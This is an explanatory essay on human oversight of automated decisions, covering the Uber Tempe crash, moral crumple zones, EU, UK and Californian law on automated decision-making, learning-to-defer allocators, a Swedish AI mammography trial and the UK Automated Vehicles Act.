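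Several of Uber's earlier decisions had made it more important for the operator to pay attention and less likely that she would. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Managers were supposed to check on operators through the in-car camera, but they did so infrequently, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

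Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had a clear view of Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the place where she had put her phone. Company policy prohibited phone use. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It does not decide legal fault.

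Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The county attorney who reviewed the evidence found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a letter that gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). A criminal court held only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, liable. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work, and that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

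### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. This protects the system and the people who designed and ran it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they believed too much water was flowing in, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident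 worse, but she objects that a story about their mistakes left out everyone who had made those mistakes likely.

The Uber case fits her description only in part. Vasquez had no useful control in the last 0.2 seconds, and if she had been watching the road until then, blaming her would be plainly unfair. But for several seconds before that, she could have prevented the death and did not look. It seems reasonable to blame her for this. She looks like a crumple zone because only she was prosecuted, although Uber had removed the second operator, disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, and relied almost entirely on the attention of one person in a monotonous job.

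Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as bad laws or workplace pressure. The Tempe crash involved all five, so an inquiry that examined only the operator would have found a real failure but missed four others. The system misclassified Herzberg, one operator did the work of two, the warning came too late, the operator looked away, and Arizona supervised the testing poorly.

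In the loan case, the officer could become a moral crumple zone even if nothing dramatic happens. The bank gives her three minutes per file, her screen shows the score in red, and refusing the loan takes one click. When the applicant complains, the records show that a human reviewed his case. The bank can then present her as the person who made the mistake, without mentioning the score, the screen or the three minutes.

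### Making the final say real

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of this and reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs, which organisations can improve. They can also cite HIIG, a German research institute, which concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped design the work, adds that the task should be stimulating and leave the person some autonomy. These proposals are sensible, but recommending them does not show that they work.

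The evidence that expertise reduces automation bias is fairly encouraging. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were about a tenth of those among the juniors (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and the cases were written descriptions rather than images. A bank could take this as some support for employing experienced loan officers. But the residents' training was in radiology, so it would be a stretch to conclude that a half-day course on automation bias would protect new loan officers from it.

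Results on explanations are mixed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation may help the officer notice that the model did not use the payslips, or it may just make the refusal seem justified.

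A more promising change is to have the officer judge the file before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before seeing the machine's answer partly offset its influence on them, although they liked the system less. Judging the file first also takes time, which the bank may have bought the model to save.

In another design, the model gives a set of answers, built to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system adopts it. If it has several, a human picks from them. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. But a loan decision has only two possible answers, so the loan officer makes the whole decision if the set contains both and has no part in it if the set contains one. A design meant to support her final say instead determines which cases she sees,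 and an applicant whom the model confidently misjudged would never reach her.

Uber's changes after the crash show how difficult it can be to tell how much human operators contribute to safety. Uber put a second operator back in the car, improved training, restored Volvo's emergency braking and rewrote its software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is good evidence for the software, but it does not show that having a second operator would have kept either operator watching the road.

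In 2022 Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world that relied on human oversight, and found little evidence that people could do what the policies required. Sterz and colleagues summarise the critique as a call for institutions to show that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so. A bank could test this at modest cost by slipping files with deliberately wrong scores into its officers' normal workload and counting how many they correct. If the officers caught most of the errors, the bank could reasonably hold an officer to account for one she missed. If they caught hardly any, the managers would know that an officer's signature was no safeguard, and would have to answer for relying on it.

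## Laws that depend on a human making the decision

An officer's signature can change which law applies to a decision, even if it is no safeguard. Some of the main rules on automated decisions take effect only if no human played a real part in the decision. Others require organisations to give a human the power to overrule the machine. Much of this law was written for decisions made either by the machine or by a person with the machine's help, so it fits less well when the two decide as equals.

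### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive turned this into a general right. Since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: an organisation has made a decision about someone, it relied "solely" on automated processing to make it, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person.

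A refused loan easily meets the last condition, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Any dispute in the loan case would be about the word "solely".

Article 22 allows a bank to let a model decide if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if legislation authorises it, or if he explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let him obtain human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision. The bank must also give him "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must put its claim before a regulator or court.

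If the officer made the decision, the applicant can still ask for his data but does not have these particular rights, so he is better protected, at least on paper, when no human looked at his file.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for breaking this rule. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

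Uber has appealed. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Part of the case therefore depends on whether a person in fact made the decision.

### When the score counts as the decision

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described the method in outline but kept the weightings secret. It argued, much as the vendor does in the loan case, that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

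The Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. By treating the score as a decision, the court put the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which had the information.

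This changes the line between advising and deciding. SCHUFA was the assistor and the bank was the executor. Although the bank had the final say, the court considered what it did with the score, much as Aghion and Tirole look beyond formal authority to real authority. An adviser's legal position therefore depends, oddly, on how someone else behaves. If one bank follows a score almost automatically and another treats it as one consideration among many, the same score is a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second.

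The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A score that decides almost every case clearly qualifies, but one that decides two-thirds of refusals would be much harder to classify.

It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies to the loan case. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and sold them to banks. In the loan case, the bank runs the vendor's model itself, so the bank is the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. It must give the applicant any explanation that Article 22 requires. A vendor that only runs the software on the bank's instructions would normally be a *processor* and would not have that duty.

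The judgment does not directly settle the case in which an officer nearly always follows her own bank's score. But it would be strange to treat that score as mere advice when it would count as a decision if another company had supplied it.

### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, the exception for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a bank that relies on this exception has to show that automation is necessary, and the applicant can object that an officer could have made the decision.

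The Commission also wanted to replace the article's opening, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the European digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise among the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

In a draft of May 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, included an amended Article 22 that was again worded as a right. But the explanatory text of the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) appears to keep the substance of the Commission's point about contracts, that the fact that a human could also make the decision would not prevent the bank from automating it.

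The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, but it is not law, and the existing Article 22 still applies. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that this should happen in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. In June, a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

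The change to the contract exception would mainly help a bank whose model refuses people on its own. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft would define "solely", so neither would do much to help classify a decision that a human and a model made together.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of their purpose, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and many used in hiring, education and policing. Systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt, unless they profile people. A loan-scoring model profiles people, so a bank cannot take it out of the high-risk class by having an officer make the final decision.

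Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where technically feasible, the provider must build the necessary oversight measures into the system before selling it. The provider can also specify measures for the organization using the system, such as a bank, to put in place. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used.

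Under Article 26, the deployer, here the bank, must use the system according to the vendor's instructions and monitor how it works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

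The overseer, for her part, must be in a position to do several things, so far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

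The Act covers two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, power and understanding, fairly thoroughly. It does less to ensure self-control, since an officer can be fully aware of automation bias and still be too tired to resist it. A regulator might treat enough time per file as part of the "support" that the bank owes her, but the Act sets no minimum.

Article 14 also does not generally require a human to approve each output. It expressly requires this for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For credit scoring, a bank could argue that it has enough oversight if someone watches the model's overall performance and can reverse individual results or stop the model.

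None of this binds the bank yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment published in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). For credit scoring, hiring and the other listed uses, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, they will apply from August 2, 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities.

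Such rules have another weakness. When the Act was still a draft, the law professor Talia Gillis pointed out in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that lawmakers require a human decision-maker but then regulate the algorithm as if it acted alone. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, but it requires bias testing only for the automated system.

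Gillis, Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin built a formal model showing that the best design for an algorithm that decides alone can differ from the best design for one that advises a person. Removing information such as an applicant's sex may make the algorithm's own output fairer. But if the person using that output is biased, the removal may not reduce the disparity in final decisions, and may even increase it. A lending algorithm could pass its fairness test while the loan officer and the algorithm together treat women worse. Gillis recommends testing the decision-making system as a whole, which would also suit an equal partnership better.

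### Tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK still regulates significant decisions according to whether a human made them, but it now generally allows solely automated ones instead of prohibiting them. The change took effect on February 5, 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations that make significant decisions this way must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

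The Act does not fully define "meaningful" human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations that specify whether human involvement in particular kinds of cases counts as meaningful.

On November 30, 2026, the UK government called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The call makes more sense as a demand that people set the limits of AI systems and be able to stop them, which would not forbid a bank from letting a model refuse loans. If "control" meant a human decision in every significant case, the call would contradict the law that the UK had brought into force that February.

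California's privacy regulator wrote the most concrete test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and their duties for automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. All three are required, so an officer with full authority who never opens the payslips does not count as involved.

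The test may matter less to banks than to employers or landlords, because California's privacy law largely exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, already covers. Applying the test to the loan case still helps show how it works.

Colorado's 2024 AI law instead covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including one about lending, whether or not a human also took part. Roughly, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Legislators then postponed the law to June 30, 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so the 2024 wording shows how such a rule can be drafted but may not match what a Colorado lender must do today.

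### The rules applied to the loan case

How these rules apply to the loan applicant depends on how the bank divided the work between the human and the AI model. For California, the table assumes that the exemption for financial data does not apply.

| Rule | Officer decides after seeing the score | Model refuses him alone under triage | Software combines the score with the officer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
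| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decision if her review is real | Automated | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered | Covered, but unclear what the overseer must be able to override |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Human decision if her involvement is meaningful | Automated, allowed with safeguards | Unclear |
| California | Human decision if she meets every part of the test | Automated | Probably automated |
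| Colorado, 2024 text | Covered if the score could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |

When the officer decides, the rules are clear, and the difficulty is proving whether she looked at the file and had the power to approve it.

Triage is the easiest case to classify under these laws. If the model refused the applicant and nobody at the bank saw his file, the decision was solely automated under the EU, UK and Californian tests. The officer's work on other applications is irrelevant, because these laws apply to individual decisions. This clarity counts against the general claim that equal partnership blurs responsibility.

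These laws are hard to apply to joint decisions. Even when the bank rejects the man on the combined score after an officer rated him a good risk, the officer's judgment still contributed to the result, so on a literal reading the bank did not base its decision solely on automated processing. But nobody with the power to change the result considered it.

A worked example helps to show how hard this is to classify. Suppose that the model and the officer each rate applicants from 0 to 100, that the bank gives the model's score a weight of 70% and the officer's rating 30%, and that an applicant needs a combined score of 60. The combined score is

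0.7 × model's score + 0.3 × officer's rating.

If the model scores our applicant at 30, that contributes 21 points. The officer can add at most 30, for a total of 51, so he fails even if she gives him full marks. Her rating is not what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query, since no rating she could give would change the outcome. Another applicant, whom the model scores at 50, starts with 35 points and gets the loan if the officer rates him at 84 or more. Whether she has a real say therefore depends on the model's score for each applicant, even within the same system.

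A regulator could reasonably find that the first refusal was solely automated and the second was not. The UK's instruction to consider the extent of profiling and the phrase "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment both suggest that the weights are relevant evidence, but neither gives a threshold. California's test is easier to apply. The officer submits her rating before the software combines the scores and cannot change the result afterwards, so she probably lacks the required authority even over the second applicant.

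The literal reading of "solely" would also have a perverse result. If the model alone refused a man, he could demand human intervention under the UK rules, and often under the GDPR. But if the officer had wanted to approve him and was overruled, he could not, because her opinion would count as the human part of the decision.

The AI Act covers the model whether or not the officer took part, but it requires that the overseer be able to override the system's "output", and what counts as the output depends on whether the combining formula is part of the AI system. If it is, the output is the combined score, and someone at the bank needs the power to approve an applicant whose combined score is below 60. If the formula is in a separate spreadsheet, the output is arguably just the model's score of 30, and the power to discard that score might be enough.

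Under the first reading, the joint decision becomes a hierarchy again, because the person who can reverse the combined score has the final say. A cautious bank might well choose this anyway, since the arrangement would be easier to defend under every rule in the table that depends on human involvement. The bank would then have to show that this person actually used that power.

### The token human

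Critics object that tests like these reward companies for adding a token human. If a model refuses applicants on its own, the bank owes them notice, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. If the bank pays a clerk to click "confirm", it can claim to owe much less. The clerk's review then does little to protect applicants, because reviewers often miss a machine's errors. The clerk may also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors the model made.

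Chiodo and colleagues similarly criticise the drafting of Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act for treating human involvement too simply and not distinguishing between the very different ways to set it up. They also warn that it is hard to prove that a person does anything meaningful. One attraction of their classification is that regulators could consistently check whether the system puts any real queries to that person.

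European data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2017 under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the machine's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo quotes the guidance. The UK's word "meaningful" and California's detailed list are also meant to rule out token reviews.

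Legally, this answers the objection, but enforcement is harder because a careless review and a careful one usually lead to the same decision. If the model is right 98% of the time and a careful officer catches every mistake, there is still a 36% chance (0.98^50) that she overrules nothing in a batch of 50 files, because the batch contains no mistakes. Over 500 files, that chance falls to about one in 24,000. A regulator with access to the bank's records could fairly easily detect an officer who was just approving the model's decisions, at least if the model's mistakes are visible in the files, but an applicant sees only one refusal and can infer almost nothing from it about how carefully the officer reviewed the file.

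The GDPR requires the bank, as controller, to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so the bank has to justify its claim that a human decided. Some banks will still find a nominal reviewer cheaper than proper safeguards, especially if they think an inspection is unlikely. Others may conclude that if their officers add nothing to the easy cases, it is more honest to let the model decide those openly, give the applicants their rights, and save the officers' time for the harder cases.

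## Equal partnership by dividing the cases

A bank that uses triage lets its model decide the easy applications and leaves the hard ones to its officers. An *allocator*, usually software, estimates whether the model can handle each application and sends it to the model or to an officer. Whichever receives the application decides it alone.

Huang and colleagues link the idea to Fitts's 1951 work on which jobs suit people and which suit machines. A bank that divides work by type of job can write the division down once, for instance by giving all mortgages to officers. An allocator sorts individual applications, so it has to predict which ones the model will get wrong.

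### How the allocator works

One design builds the allocator into the model. For example, a loan model normally has two possible answers, approve and refuse. The developer adds a third, "pass to a human", and trains the model to give that answer on applications it would probably misjudge. A language model can do much the same by outputting a special marker that passes the question to a person.

In the other design, a separate program, the allocator, screens each application. Huang and colleagues describe one version in which a small neural network calculates the probability that the model is wrong, and another in which ChatGPT rates how hard the case is. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the case goes to a human. Choosing the threshold is difficult. In 2021, Wilder and colleagues proposed one that adjusts automatically to how uncertain the model and the allocator are.

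A fixed threshold is easier to audit than a built-in allocator, because it is a number that a manager can sign off on and a regulator can question. With an allocator, the developer makes the same trade-off during training, where outsiders will struggle to see it.

Many allocators rely on the model's confidence in its own answers, which helps only if that confidence is *calibrated*. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) defines this to mean that predictions made with confidence p should be correct with probability p. Suppose the bank's model is 96% confident about a group of self-employed applicants but right about only 85% of them. The allocator will then leave the model many files that the bank meant for the officer.

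Researchers call the trained version of this *learning to defer*. *Who Takes the Lead* (2026) describes it as learning when a model should make a prediction and when it should pass the decision to a human expert. Early papers include one by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

The underlying rule is short. Let m be the model's chance of getting a particular application wrong, h the officer's chance of getting it wrong, and c the price of her time, measured in errors. The expected cost of mistakes and time together is lowest if the bank sends her the application whenever

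h + c < m.

A file that is hard for the model may be just as hard for her, so the bank needs to know h as well as m. Huang and colleagues write that current methods mostly assess only the model, because human ability is difficult to measure and depends on things like emotion and self-control.

Newer methods are also designed to learn about the people. In one experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system could consult three simulated experts, each of whom knew four of the ten kinds of image well. It learned to send images to the more suitable experts and to handle other images itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer* deals with experts who may be busy, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with experts whose performance changes over time. Both problems would arise at a bank, where officers have queues and get tired.

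### What a threshold does to 1,000 applications

In an example with invented numbers, the bank receives 1,000 applications and can choose between two thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the model handles only the applications on which it seems very reliable.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 800 files, 4% wrong: 32 errors | 900 files, 6% wrong: 54 errors |
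| Officer decides | 200 files, 15% wrong: 30 errors | 100 files, 20% wrong: 20 errors |
| Total | 62 errors | 74 errors |

The looser threshold causes 12 more errors. It also makes both parties look worse, although neither has changed, because the model now takes some harder files and the officer keeps only the hardest. A manager who saw the officer's error rate rise from 15% to 20% might well conclude that she had become careless, even though she was deciding her remaining files just as she had before.

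The whole difference comes from the 100 files that moved from the officer to the model. If nothing else changed, the model made 22 errors on them (54 − 32), where the officer would have made 10 (30 − 20). She would have been right about at least 12 of the 22 applicants whom the model misjudged, but nobody knows which ones unless she reads their files.

An investigator who reviewed the 74 wrong decisions one at a time would not find that the bank's choice of threshold led to 12 extra errors. It is clear who made each decision, and each error probably has a local cause, such as a missing record or a misread payslip. The investigator can see the threshold's effect only by comparing it with a threshold that the bank did not choose.

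The bank may still have a case for the looser threshold, which saves about 33 hours of the officer's time at 20 minutes a file and may get applicants their answers sooner. Because the time saved mainly benefits the bank, while applicants are harmed when it wrongly refuses them, somebody at the bank should be able to defend the choice of threshold.

### Who answers for the allocation

Triage gives each application one decider, but someone must also answer for how the applications were divided. If the model refused the man in the loan case without the officer seeing his file, he would do better to ask why the bank left the decision to the model.

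If a manager set the threshold, that manager can answer for it. Accountability is harder to assign when the allocator is a model that learned the threshold itself, because neither it nor the model that scored the loan is a legal person.

"The system learned it" is a poor defence, though, because the system needed a goal to learn towards, and that goal includes a penalty for using the officer's time. In the image experiment, the researchers set a penalty of 1 for an expert's wrong answer and 0.05 for each consultation, before rescaling the total. With those penalties, the officer's expected total for each of the 100 files that moved is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is less than the model's 0.22, so the files go to her. If the consultation penalty is 0.15, her total rises to 0.25 and the model keeps them. Whoever chose that penalty in effect chose who would read those files, even if they never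 looked at a threshold.

At many banks, the person who chose the allocator's price setting might work for the vendor. The vendor should then be able to tell the bank how it set the price and tested the allocator. The bank would still be accountable, because it could have asked for a different setting.

A further model might choose the price as well, perhaps to maximise the bank's profit. A person would still have chosen that goal and put the system into use, so the chain of decisions would still end with people. However, if the bank says "We told the system to maximise profit", that identifies who should bear the consequences of a mistake but hardly explains why nobody read this man's payslips. With each further layer of automation, the bank can still correct the decision and bear its consequences, but it can explain less about why the decision was made.

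Allocation can also depend on factors unrelated to the applicant. If the bank's allocator accounts for officers' workloads, two men with identical files might get different deciders because one applied on a busy Monday. To explain the difference afterwards, the bank would need a record of each file's estimated risk, the threshold or price in force at the time, and who approved it.

A record of allocations doesn't show whether the allocator works. Huang and colleagues point out that triage has no feedback loop, so humans don't correct the model on the cases it keeps. The problem is worse in lending, because a bank finds out when a borrower defaults but not whether someone it refused would have repaid.

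The bank could have an officer recheck a random sample of the model's files. The sample would have to be large, as it would for checking an officer's reviews. If she catches every mistake, she should find about 19 in 480 files if the model's true error rate is 4% and about 29 if it is 6%, a difference that a manager could begin to act on. Rechecking takes some of the time that triage was meant to save, but without it the bank is mostly guessing how often the model is wrong on applications that no person sees.

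### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports on a large Swedish trial of AI sorting in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored every examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

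*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
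| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse. In the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 80,000 women, AI support cut the number of readings by 44.3%. The trial tested the sorting together with the risk scores and the marks, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from sorting.

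The radiologists stayed responsible for the result in the sense that they decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. The software allocated a second radiologist but cleared and recalled nobody by itself, so this was not full triage. The arrangement also differs from one in which the model is one of the two readers.

The software still had a lot of influence. The researchers instructed radiologists to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. This instruction covered around 400 women in the AI group at the time of the earlier analysis, when radiologists had recalled 861 in total. It may have affected a large share of the recalls, though radiologists would probably have recalled many of those women anyway.

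The trial shows how people can answer for an allocation. The researchers fixed the sorting rule in a protocol, obtained approval from the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, and set in advance a minimum detection rate, below which they would not have considered the procedure safe. They also let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. They knew the rule would send some cancers to a single reader, because in earlier studies of the same software 10% to 13% of the cancers found at screening had scores below 10. If a lone radiologist misses one of these cancers, she can answer for her reading, but the people who adopted the rule have to answer for the lack of a second reader.

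Outside the trial, whoever runs the screening has that duty. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method. Each region needs someone to check that the score still sorts cases well on the region's own machines and patients.

### Who is driving at each moment

A bank allocates each application once, but *Who Takes the Lead* notes that longer tasks may need control to be allocated repeatedly. For example, when a car drives itself on the motorway and hands back control at the exit, the software and the driver each control part of the same journey.

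The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns criminal responsibility according to who is driving at each moment. When an authorised vehicle's self-driving feature is on, a person in the driving seat who is able to take control but is not controlling the vehicle is the *user-in-charge*, and she is not criminally liable for how it drives. She must be awake and fit to drive, but the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that she need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. Her duty is far lighter than that of the Uber operator in Tempe, who had to watch the road throughout.

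Every authorised vehicle must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or other legal person with general responsibility for making sure it drives safely and legally. A car cannot commit a crime, so the regulator considers whether its manoeuvre would have been an offence if a person had been in control. If so, the regulator can fine the entity or suspend the authorisation. The entity must have good financial standing, which should make it harder to give the role to a company with no assets.

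The software returns control through a *transition demand*, a signal that the user-in-charge must take over by the end of a set *transition period*. She must be able to notice the signal and have enough time to prepare. The car must drive safely during the period, alert her again when it ends, and respond safely if she has not taken over. The immunity generally ends with the period, even if she has not taken over.

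The effect depends on the order of events. Assume a transition period of 10 seconds.

| What happens | Does she have immunity? |
|---|---|
| After 8 seconds, before she takes over, the car runs a red light | Yes |
| She takes over after 6 seconds, and a second later hits another car because of how the software had steered | Yes, if her own driving was careful and competent |
| She does not respond, and after 12 seconds the car commits an offence because it failed to deal safely with her lack of response, as its authorisation required | Yes |
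| She does not respond, and after 12 seconds the car commits an offence although it met that requirement | No |

The immunity also doesn't cover some parking offences or unpaid tolls, and she loses it if she deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. In court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will mostly be in the car's data, which the company may hold. The Act allows regulations requiring the company to record and share this data, and they could matter to her as much as the immunity.

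Most of this is not yet in force. The official text, updated to June 12, 2026, still lists the user-in-charge provisions as prospective. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. The Department for Transport has said the full Act will take effect from the second half of 2027.

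A few provisions have taken effect. Those on tampering and unsuitable parts did so in January 2026. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on May 15. From January 7, 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" unless it is listed or authorised as such, which should reduce the number of drivers who wrongly believe they can leave the driving to the car.

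### When the handover fails

A rule that assigns responsibility by who is driving depends on people being able to carry out the handover. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires that drivers get at least 10 seconds to take over. At 70 mph, a car covers about 313 metres in that time, and the person in the seat may have been watching a film. The Act sets no minimum, and a draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves the manufacturer to justify the period it chooses. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport was still asking how safely drivers can resume control and whether to set a minimum. If the period is too short for an ordinary person, the user-in-charge could become a moral crumple zone when it ends.

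The Act deals better with cases where the software fails to notice a danger and does not ask the driver to take over. The driver keeps her immunity, and the regulator can act against the company. It seems fair that drivers bear the risk of ignoring a request and the company bears the risk of its software not making one, since each can do something about the risk it bears.

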